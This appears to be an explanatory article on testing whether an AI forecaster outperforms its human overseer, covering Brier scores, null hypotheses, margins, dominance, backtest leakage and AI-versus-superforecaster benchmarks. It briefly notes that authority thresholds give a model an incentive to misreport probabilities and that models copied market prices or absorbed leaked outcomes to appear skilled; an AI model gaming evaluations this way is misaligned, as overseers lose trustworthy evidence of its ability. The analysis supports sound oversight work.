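# Establishing from a finite track record that a learned predictor outperforms its overseer

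## What is being compared, and the statistics needed to compare it

A learned predictor is a model, trained on data, that gives probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Its overseer is the person, team or weaker model that now makes the decisions that depend on those events. Their track record is a finite list of events that both have forecast, with the two forecasts and the outcome for each. The overseer has to judge from that list whether the predictor forecasts better, and whether the evidence justifies letting it make decisions that the overseer now makes.

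Meteorologists and economists have compared rival forecasters for decades and developed most of the tools for doing so. Such comparisons have become pressing for AI because models now forecast about as well as the people who might oversee them. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) finds that the best models likely match people known for unusually accurate forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots.

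### Checking forecasts without checking the reasoning

Suppose a regional health agency must decide each week whether to call extra staff into each of its hospitals. Its planning team, the overseer, gives a probability h that admissions at a hospital will exceed a set number, and a model gives a probability m for the same event. A week later, the hospital's count determines the outcome y, which is 1 if admissions exceeded the number and 0 if they did not. After some months, the agency has to decide whether to staff the hospitals by the team's probabilities or the model's.

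The team may not know how the model produces its figures. Research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, starts from this difficulty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the inner workings of powerful models as increasingly intractable to verify, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that people who cannot compute a function themselves have no obvious way to check that a trained model computes it. Some tasks avoid the problem because the answer comes with a certificate. For example, a model that declares a logical formula satisfiable can supply values that satisfy it, and anyone can plug them in. A forecast has no certificate, but once the outcome is known, the team can compare the forecast with the actual admissions count without understanding the model's reasoning.

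Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, build their method on this separation. They compare the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games using only the forecasts and the outcomes, without modelling how either source produced its probabilities. A good record does not show why a model does well, so it does not show in what circumstances the model would stop doing well. This approach also covers only events whose outcomes someone can establish within a useful time.

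### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome y, or (q − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens (y = 1) and 0.36 if it does not (y = 0).

Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount. Statisticians now call such a score proper: a forecaster who believes that the event has probability p can never lower her expected loss by reporting something other than p. If every other report actually raises her expected loss, the score is strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes one line, which Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets out:

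expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the same for every forecaster. The term (q − p)² depends on the report and is zero only when q equals p. A planner who believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 therefore expects a loss of 0.24. If she reports 0.8 instead, she expects 0.28, and if she reports 1, she expects 0.40.

Other reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Choe and Ramdas give the plain gap |q − y| as an example of an improper score. Under it, the same planner has an expected loss of 0.48 if she reports her belief and only 0.40 if she reports 1, so she does better by exaggerating. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it has no upper limit, and a forecast of 0 for an event that then occurs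 receives an infinite loss.

Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The agency should therefore choose which proper score to use before it sees the results.

A proper scoring rule also fails to ensure honest forecasts when the forecaster cares about something other than the expected score. In *Who has the best probabilities*, MacKay (2025) describes leading the first World Cup prediction tournament held by the mathematics department at York with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted much more cautious probabilities than those he had calculated. A rule that gives a model authority once its score passes some threshold creates a similar incentive to misreport probabilities.

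### One question, then a hundred

Suppose that for one hospital in one week, the team's forecast is h = 0.6, the model's is m = 0.8, and the true chance is 0.8, so the model is exactly right. Nobody learns the true chance in practice, but it is assumed here to show what a record would look like if the model really were better. By Aldous's formula, the team's expected loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 and the model's is 0.16. The score difference d is the team's loss minus the model's, so positive values favour the model. Its expected value here is 0.04.

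| | Chance | Team's loss | Model's loss | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions pass the number | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.12 |
| Admissions do not pass it | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Expected value | | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.04 |

The model's advantage of 0.04 is an average over questions. The model scores 0.12 better than the team when the event happens, which is four times in five, and 0.28 worse when it doesn't, even though its probabilities are perfect. MacKay's formula for the variance of the difference, 4p(1 − p)(m − h)², gives a standard deviation of 0.16 on a single question, which is four times the advantage.

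More questions tend to reduce sampling error, the gap between the average d in the record and the average over an endless supply of similar questions. The typical size of this gap, the standard error, is 0.16 divided by the square root of the number of questions if the questions are independent, or 0.032 for 25 questions and 0.016 for 100. The model would still finish behind the team about 11% of the time over 25 questions exactly like this one, and less than 1% of the time over 100.

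An agency that does not know the true chances can still bound this error. MacKay shows that, because 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the standard error is at most the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of forecasts divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the forecasts differ by 0.2 on each of 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.02.

The example is also easy because it compares a perfect forecaster with a team that is off by 0.2. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true chances spread from 0.05 to 0.95. There too, a perfect forecaster beat one with typical errors of 0.2 in 99% of cases, but a forecaster with typical errors of 0.10 beat one with typical errors of 0.15 only 78% of the time. Real contests can be closer still. MacKay won his tournament by an average of 0.002 over 64 matches. He thinks a margin of about 0.02 would show that the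 winner was almost certainly the best forecaster, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

### Testing whether the advantage is real

Suppose the record holds 100 questions like the one above, and admissions passed the number in 80 of them. The average d is 0.04. How easily could a model with no advantage have produced that average?

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to refute, here that the model is no better than the team. If the team forecasts 0.6 and the model forecasts 0.8, the model has the better expected Brier score only when the true chance is above the midpoint, 0.7, so the null hypothesis is that the chance is 0.7 or less. It is one-sided because the agency would keep the team in charge whether the model were equal or worse.

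The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the model as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the calculation are true. If the chance of admissions passing the number were 0.7 in each case, they would pass it in 80 or more cases out of 100 about 1.6% of the time, so p = 0.016. A record of 20 cases out of 25 has the same average d, but its p-value is 0.19.

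The calculation behind the first figure assumes the null hypothesis that the model is no better than the team, so it cannot also yield the probability of that hypothesis, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Many people would still read the figure as a 1.6% chance that the model is no better. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found persistent misreadings in all groups.

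A large p-value does not establish that two teams are equally good. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead over the bots, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that wide, in one direction or the other, about 93.5% of the time. But the same data may also fit a considerable advantage for either side.

A confidence interval gives the range of advantages consistent with the data. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% intervals computed from many records will contain the true value 95% of the time. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. For the record of 100 questions, it runs from 0.009 to 0.071, so every value in it favours the model. For 25 questions, it runs from −0.023 to 0.103, so the model could be somewhat worse than the team or have more than twice its true advantage.

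To act on the result, the agency needs to fix a rule in advance. Suppose it declares the model better when the p-value is at most 0.05, which on 100 questions requires at least 78 events. A false positive is a declaration that the model is better when it is not. If the true chance is exactly 0.7, this would happen in 4.8% of records. The 4.8% describes the rule over many uses and, as Greenland and colleagues stress, is not the chance that a particular declaration is mistaken.

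Power is the probability that the rule detects an advantage that exists. With a true chance of 0.8, power is 74% for 100 questions but only 23% for 25. On the shorter record, the agency would usually miss a model that is better by 0.04 per question, so failing the test on 25 questions is weak evidence against the model.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about hospitals in one city would not be, because the hospitals share the same wave of influenza. The figures also assume that the agency decided on the length of the record beforehand. People who receive results every week are tempted to stop when the numbers look convincing. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this practice and found that the false-positive rate of common tests could reach 15% instead of the nominal 5%. They propose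 using e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid under such stopping.

### Has been better, will be better, would decide better

The tests above assess whether the model has been better on the questions in the record. The null hypothesis can concern its average advantage (the weak null) or its advantage on each question (the strong null). Either way, the test covers only past questions, but the agency wants to staff hospitals next winter, so it also needs to know whether the model will still be better then.

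Choe and Ramdas distinguish the claim that one forecaster has done better from the claim that it will do better, and they make only the first claim for their methods. Because those methods allow the events and the forecasters to change in any way, they support no conclusion about questions that have not yet resolved. To extrapolate, the agency has to add an assumption, for instance that next winter's admissions will follow the same patterns as last winter's and that nobody will retrain the model in between. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but the agency cannot prove it from the record.

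The record may not show whether the model would be better at the decisions handed to it, because those decisions may concern other events. A hundred ordinary weeks, for example, provide little evidence about performance in an epidemic. Even on the same events, a better Brier score need not produce better decisions. Suppose the agency calls in staff whenever the probability exceeds a threshold θ, where a needless call incurs a loss of θ and a missed one a loss of 1 − θ. At a threshold of 0.5, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 both lead to a call, so the model's Brier advantage of 0.04 does not help the agency. A score based on that threshold alone is proper, but it gives the same value to any two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes. At a threshold of 0.7, only the model's forecast of 0.8 leads to a call. If the true chance is 0.8, calling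 has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, compared with 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for not calling.

According to Henzi and Ziegel, under mild conditions every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these threshold costs. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally. In the example, all of the 0.04 comes from thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. An agency that sets its threshold at 0.3, because a missed call would be so harmful, would have called in the staff on either forecast. On questions like this one, it would gain nothing by following the model, even with conclusive evidence that the model has the lower Brier score.

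## Stating the claim to be tested

Before testing whether the model is better, the agency has to decide whether "better" means on some questions or on average, and by any amount or by enough to matter. It also has to choose the score and whom to compare the model with. The same record can support one version of the claim but not another. If the agency chooses the version after seeing the results, it can often find one that the record supports, and the test's stated error rate no longer holds.

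### The strong null and the weak null

Let δₜ be the expected score difference on question t, given the information available when the team and the model made their forecasts. For the Brier score, it depends on the true chance p as follows:

δ = 2(m − h)(p − (h + m)/2)

With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 and a true chance of 0.8, this gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, the advantage in the earlier example. Let Δₜ be the average of δ₁, δ₂ and so on up to δₜ. The two one-sided null hypotheses are then:

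- Strong null: δₜ ≤ 0 for every t. The model is not better on any question.
- Weak null: Δₜ ≤ 0 for every t. The model's average advantage has never been above zero.

If the strong null is true, so is the weak null, because an average of numbers that are all zero or negative cannot be positive. The reverse does not hold, as an example from Choe and Ramdas shows. Suppose one forecaster is better by 0.1 on Sundays and worse by 1, the largest possible difference on the Brier scale, on the other six days. Its average advantage over a week is (0.1 − 6)/7, or about −0.84, so the weak null is true and almost anyone would prefer the other forecaster. The strong null is still false because of the Sundays, so a powerful test will eventually reject it.

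The weak null has a milder form of the same problem, because it covers the average at every moment and not only the latest one. Suppose the model is better by 0.04 on the first 100 questions and worse by 0.04 on the next 200. The average is +0.04 after 100 questions and about −0.013 after 300. An agency that rejected the weak null at question 100 was right to do so, but by question 300 the team is ahead. To know who is ahead now, the agency needs an estimate of the current Δₜ, which a confidence sequence provides.

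Tests of the two nulls can also give different results on real forecasts. Choe and Ramdas compared two statistical methods for correcting rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, using 1,809 forecasts. They found strong evidence against the strong null but not against the weak one. They concluded that the first method had done better at some point between 2012 and 2017, but that there wasn't enough evidence that it had done better on average.

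Henzi and Ziegel recommend testing the strong null when comparing a new method with an established one. Rejecting it means that the new method does better in at least some situations, which they regard as a minimal requirement. Choe and Ramdas reply that we rarely believe the strong null for two unrelated forecasters, so rejecting it may be unsurprising. They would use it in cases such as when one data scientist has built both sets of forecasts and given one of them more information. A planning team and a model are closer to unrelated forecasters. Rejecting the strong null might justify a longer trial of the model, but a general handover needs evidence about average performance.

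A claim about one class of questions falls between "on some question" and "on average over everything". Henzi and Ziegel let the user restrict the null hypothesis to questions that meet a condition, as long as the user can check the condition when the forecasts are made. In their study, they compared heavy-rain warnings only on days when at least one method gave heavy rain a probability of 50% or more. Selecting questions by their outcomes would distort the comparison. Suppose the team forecasts 0.6, which is the true chance, and the model forecasts 0.8. If the agency looks only at weeks when admissions did pass the number, the team's loss is 0.16 and the model's is 0.04, so the model looks much better even though its forecast is worse.

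### Equal accuracy given current information

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, observed that earlier work had considered only which forecast was more accurate on average. They asked whether one can predict which forecast will be more accurate at a future date. Their null hypothesis is that δₜ = 0 for every t. Their earlier working paper (Giacomini and White, 2003) interprets this to mean that nobody can tell, from what is known today, which forecast will do better.

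Suppose the model is better than the team by 0.04 in ordinary weeks and worse by 0.04 in holiday weeks, and the record contains equal numbers of each. The model and the team are equally accurate on average, but Giacomini and White's null is false, because the type of week predicts which will be more accurate. An agency that knew this could follow the model in ordinary weeks and the team in holiday weeks. The 2006 article proposes this kind of decision rule, which uses current information to choose a forecast for each date.

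The working paper also changes the comparison from one between models to one between whole forecasting methods, including the choice of data and the procedure for estimating the model, since a good model with badly estimated parameters can forecast poorly. The agency's claim should therefore specify whether the model's developers will retrain it, and how.

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this null is almost never true. Under the formula for δ, two different forecasts give a δ of zero only when the true chance lies exactly halfway between them. The chance would have to be 0.7 when the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.5 if the next week's forecasts are 0.3 and 0.7. Hospital admissions would have to follow the errors of the people and models that forecast them, which Zhu and Timmermann call "quite unnatural". They also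 prove that the null must fail if both forecasts use only a fixed window of recent data while the expected outcome depends on anything older.

Their objection matters in practice because Giacomini and White's test relies on the null to calculate its margin of error. In one of Zhu and Timmermann's simulations, with skewed errors and records of 100 forecasts, the two forecasts were equally accurate on average, but the test rejected equality 26% of the time instead of 5%.

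Henzi and Ziegel respond that the criticism does not directly apply to one-sided hypotheses. With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, the strong null is true on that question for any chance up to 0.7, not just for a single value. This is a good reason for an overseer to prefer a one-sided claim, which also fits the agency's decision better.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

The claims so far concern superiority, meaning an advantage above zero. If the model costs little to run and frees the planners for other work, the agency may accept a model that is not much worse than they are. It then chooses a margin, the largest disadvantage it would accept, and tests for non-inferiority. If it wanted, for example, to use the planners and the model interchangeably, it would test for equivalence, the claim that the two differ by less than the margin in either direction.

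The table applies a margin of 0.03 to the two records from the earlier example, both of which had an average advantage of 0.04. Δ is the average expected advantage over the whole record, and a claim counts as shown if the approximate 95% interval excludes every value in its null hypothesis.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | 25 questions (−0.023 to 0.103) | 100 questions (0.009 to 0.071) |
|---|---|---|---|
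| Superiority | Δ ≤ 0 | Not shown | Shown |
| Non-inferiority | Δ ≤ −0.03 | Shown | Shown |
| Equivalence | Δ ≤ −0.03 or Δ ≥ 0.03 | Not shown | Not shown |

With a margin of 0.02 instead of 0.03, the shorter record would not show non-inferiority. An agency that picked its margin after seeing the interval could therefore get whichever answer it wanted.

A margin in Brier points is hard to judge, but a manager can say whether a margin is acceptable if the agency expresses it in terms of its own decisions. Suppose the agency calls in staff when the probability exceeds 0.3, so that failing to call them in when they are needed incurs a loss of 0.7. If it measures performance by these losses, a margin of 0.007 per decision allows the equivalent of one extra such failure per hundred decisions.

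Margins can also accumulate. If the agency replaces its model every year and allows each new model to be up to 0.03 worse than the last, the fifth could be 0.15 worse than the planners. Comparing every new model with the planners' original standard prevents this, if the agency still has forecasts made to that standard.

To establish parity, the agency has to test for equivalence within the margin, and a short record makes parity harder to establish on such a test. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a short record will produce that result for almost any pair of forecasters. Suppose the team forecasts 0.6 and the model 0.8 on each of 25 questions, and the true chance is 0.6, so that the model is worse by 0.04 on each. A test at the 5% level for whether the team is better would miss the difference in about 73% of such records. An agency that read those results as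 parity would hand over to the worse forecaster most of the time, and more often the less data it collected.

For the Frankfurt rain forecasts, Choe and Ramdas did not find enough evidence that the first method was better on average. On the same data, Henzi and Ziegel report average Brier scores of 0.109 and 0.114, and a one-sided p-value of 0.02 from the Diebold–Mariano test, a classical test of average scores. Choe and Ramdas's method makes fewer assumptions and stays valid however often one looks at the data, so it needs more evidence to reject the weak null. Its failure to do so does not suggest that the two methods were equally good.

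### How the scoring rule can change the winner

Suppose the true chance of a surge in admissions is 0.1, the team's forecast is 0.25 and the model's is 0.01. The model has the better expected Brier score, 0.0981 against the team's 0.1125, where lower is better. Under the logarithmic score, the team does better, with an expected loss of about 0.40 against the model's 0.47. Both scores are proper, but they rank the forecasters differently because the logarithmic loss is very large when a forecaster gives 1% to something that then happens.

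Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that every suitable score ranks two forecasters the same way if both use correct models without estimation error and one has all the information that the other has. A planning team and a model are unlikely to meet these conditions, because the planners may hear things from the wards that the model never receives, and the model may use thousands of past records that no planner has read. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared a wide variety of strictly proper scores on forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly with the choice of score.

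Two scores can rank the same forecasts differently because they weight decision thresholds differently. Each score can be broken into the losses from the staffing decision at each threshold θ, which are θ for a needless call and 1 − θ for a missed one. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls these elementary scores. Two forecasts receive different elementary scores only if the threshold lies between them. In the example, these are the thresholds from 0.01 to 0.25, where the team's forecast leads to a call and the model's does not. At these thresholds, the team's expected loss minus the model's is 0.9θ − 0.1(1 − θ), or θ − 0.1. An agency with a threshold of 0.05, for which a missed call is nineteen times as harmful as a needless one, does better with the team by 0.05 per decision. An agency with a threshold of 0.2 does better with the model by 0.10. The Brier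 score weights all thresholds equally, and it favours the model because more of the relevant thresholds lie above 0.1 than below it. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which favours the team here.

One forecaster dominates another if its expected elementary score is no worse at any threshold. It is then at least as good under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If the curves cross, neither forecaster dominates in the record.

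Two forecasters' score curves often cross, so neither has the lower average score at every threshold. Among ten simulated forecasters of 21 world events, Ehm and colleagues found that one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. In a real comparison of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters, a survey of professional forecasters had a lower average score than a simple statistical model at every threshold, but the confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds.

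Dominance is hard to establish because only part of the record bears on each threshold. If a team and a model typically differ by 0.2 and their forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, only about a fifth of the questions provide any evidence about a given threshold. The agency must also guard against chance results at many thresholds at once. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, report that existing tests become unreliable as the number of loss functions compared grows, and they propose a more reliable one.

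Showing that the team does not dominate the model is much easier than showing that the model dominates the team, and the two results are easy to confuse. If the team forecasts 0.6 and the model 0.8, Henzi and Ziegel's analysis implies that the team's dominance fails once the true chance exceeds 0.6. At a chance of 0.65, the team does not dominate, but it still has the better expected Brier score. Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, tested dominance in both directions on the recession forecasts. They rejected the hypothesis that the statistical model dominated the survey, with p-values of 0.01 and below. They found no evidence against the hypothesis that the survey dominated the model, but that alone does not prove that it did.

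An agency that knows how much loss each kind of error causes can avoid most of this difficulty. Patton argues that forecast users should name the single loss function that matters to them. Ehm and colleagues agree when that is possible, but recommend Murphy diagrams when many people use the same forecasts or the losses are unknown. If the agency's threshold varies across hospitals between, say, 0.2 and 0.4, the agency can test for dominance over that range alone.

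### Choosing the comparator

The agency also has to decide whose forecasts the model must beat. The obvious comparator is the team working alone, as it did before it had the model. Ehm and Krüger distinguish a user who must choose between two forecasts from one who has both and wonders whether she can ignore one. In the second case, one forecast "encompasses" the other if it makes the other redundant.

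Their own example of dominance shows that a dominated forecaster can still be useful. The outcome is the sum of two independent quantities, and each forecaster observes the current value of one of them. The forecaster who observes the more variable quantity dominates the other. Each forecast is the sum of a shared part, which follows from the previous outcome, and the latest change in the quantity that its forecaster observes. Anyone who knows the shared part can add the two forecasts, subtract that part once and obtain the new outcome exactly. Dropping the dominated forecaster would lose information that the other does not have.

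Even a plain average of the two forecasts can be hard to beat. Its Brier loss on any question is

½(team's loss) + ½(model's loss) − ¼(h − m)²

The model alone therefore beats the average only if its mean advantage over the team is more than half the mean squared gap between their forecasts. If the forecasts differ by 0.2, the advantage must exceed 0.02. The model in the earlier example has an advantage of 0.04, so it passes. A model with an advantage of 0.01 would be better than the team but worse than the average by 0.005. An agency that tested this model only against the team would hand forecasting over to it and get worse forecasts than by averaging the two sets it already had.

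The realistic alternative to a handover is often a team that sees the model's forecast before settling on its own. A model that beats the unaided team may not beat this assisted team, whose members may correct the model where they have information it lacks, or may overrule it where it was right. The agency therefore needs forecasts that the planners made after seeing the model's forecast. When they repeat the model's forecast, d is zero, so all the evidence comes from the questions on which they change it. If they rarely change it, even a long list of questions may provide little evidence about whether their changes help.

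## Collecting a fair record: AI systems against professional forecasters

With its claim settled, the agency needs a list of questions on which to test it. From 2024 to 2026, the organisers of contests between AI systems and skilled human forecasters faced the same task. Their experience suggests six rules:

- Fix both forecasts before anyone can know the outcome.
- Put the same questions to both sides at the same time.
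- Stop each side from seeing the other's answers.
- Let a third party choose the questions.
- Log which version of the model made each forecast.
- Count every question and every entrant, including those that did badly.

People are most tempted to break the first rule, because a record that obeys it grows only as fast as events unfold.

### Forecasts fixed before the outcomes

A backtest is quicker. The agency gives the model the information available on some past date and asks it to forecast admissions for later weeks, which are already on file. Five past winters could supply hundreds of questions in an afternoon. The danger is leakage, where information about the outcomes reaches the model before it answers.

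The most obvious way for a model to already know an outcome is from its training data. Developers usually state a cutoff date for this data, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the date is only a guideline. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in mid-November. They concede that it might have guessed, since the press was already discussing the visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit on what its training data could include.

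A search tool can also leak later information, even if it returns only pages dated before the forecast. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars carry current headlines. Search rankings also reflect what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues ran a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

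The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A forecaster who receives it in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered with little or no forecasting for this kind of reason. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

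Even faint leakage can distort a comparison badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the model's honest forecast and the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the leaked information that the model has absorbed. The mixture multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w and its Brier loss by (1 − w)². Absorbing half of the information therefore cuts the loss by 75%, and absorbing 30% cuts it by 51%.

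Suppose the model is no better than the planners, and without leakage both would forecast 0.6 when the true chance is 0.6. Each would then have an expected loss of 0.24. With w at one half, leakage moves the model's forecast to 0.8 in weeks when admissions passed the number and to 0.3 in weeks when they did not, which lowers its expected loss to 0.06. The model then appears better by 0.18 per question, more than four times the real advantage of 0.04 in the earlier example. Leakage of this strength on 22 questions out of 100 would produce an apparent advantage of about 0.04.

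Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could be in the training data. Relative to the crowd's forecasts, four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points. This is likely because a model's training data is most informative about the period around its cutoff and then goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are. Given only those scores, the model's average loss without leakage could be anything from the observed loss up to 1, the worst possible.

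Telling memorised answers from genuine knowledge takes outside information. If the model's cutoff date is known, one method is to look for a sudden jump in its losses there, because genuine knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop at once. Another is to compare how its scores change across the cutoff with how the scores of a second model, which has not seen the answers, change over the same period. This works only if, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. Zhang and Stadie planted leakage in one of two otherwise identical models and confirmed that the methods work. In leading commercial models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models whose before-and-after scores had looked suspicious.

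A hospital agency is unlikely to have the data for such an analysis. It can avoid the problem by sending the planners' and the model's forecasts to a third party each week, before the admissions occur.

### The same questions at the same time

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters, follows the first rule. It issues 500 forecasting questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series such as inflation rates and riot counts, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

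The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 announcement of likely parity on this benchmark. Its tests of equal accuracy between AI systems and superforecasters gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these tests rejects equal accuracy, but establishing parity requires specifying how small a difference would count as parity, and the announcement does not do so. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

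The comparison also breaks the second rule. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the institute had not asked them again by the time of the announcement. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of those questions, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. Raw scores on different questions are not comparable, because even a forecaster who always gives the true probability has an expected Brier loss of about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and 0.25 when it is 0.5. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier loss of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On a data-series question, it estimates the difficulty from the scores of the forecasters who answered that question.

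The adjustment for market questions is neutral only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, finds instead that the average entrant does best relative to the market where the market is least certain. Performance relative to the market differs by 0.035 Brier points between the most and least certain questions, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. The correction for superforecasters is only 0.0006, because they answered more questions of middling certainty and fewer near-certain ones than the AI systems did, and the two effects almost cancel.

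Adjusting for question difficulty cannot show how well the human forecasters would do today or under their usual working conditions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally work together and update them. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is a valid limit on what the comparison can show. The institute shares part of the concern. It warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

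If the agency compared the model's forecasts from this winter with the planners' forecasts from two winters ago, it could not easily tell whether the model was better or the influenza season was more predictable. The comparison would also leave out whatever the planners had learned since.

The agency should keep the forecasts as well as the scores. ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives 50. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed. The index fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions to each adjusted score before computing the index, and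 that average had risen. Comparing the humans' April figure with a model's August figure would therefore have underrated the model.

### Forecasters who can see the other side's answers

On the leaderboard the institute used for its announcement, entrants may use any tools they like, and ForecastBench gives them a market price for each market question, which is ten days old when forecasts are due. According to Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4.5 and several other models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point.

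ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the market price. Dominus reports a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts worse on balance. The superforecasters also had the price, so the market questions measure what each side can add to it.

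Dominus then tested whether entrants improved on the market price. Of 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the entrants were shown, but the test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which are measured against the price on the day the forecasts were due. Entrants were not shown that later price, which is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the price they were shown. Probably fewer than 442 entrants therefore did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and a few may have beaten it.

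A simpler count in the same analysis does use the older price, which is the one entrants were given. In that count, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than copying that price would have, although the count does not account for chance.

Copying would matter even more to the agency. Suppose the planners circulate their forecasts in a weekly bulletin and the model receives it. The model can then match the planners by repeating their figures, and beat them by making small corrections. After a handover, the planners would stop forecasting and the model would lose the source of its accuracy. To prevent this, the agency has to withhold the bulletin from the model while collecting the record.

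Blocking one document may not be enough, because models with a search tool can find other human forecasts, and their training data can contain them too. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad on which people had been betting, and explaining their bets, since May 2023. Dominus stresses that close agreement does not prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. Comparing ForecastBench's baseline models with and without the price is more informative, and the agency could run the same experiment with the bulletin.

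### Ten professionals against the ten best bots

Metaculus has come closest to following all six rules. In a series now called FutureEval, it has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots in six seasons. Each bot searches for information, queries one or more language models and submits a forecast without human help.

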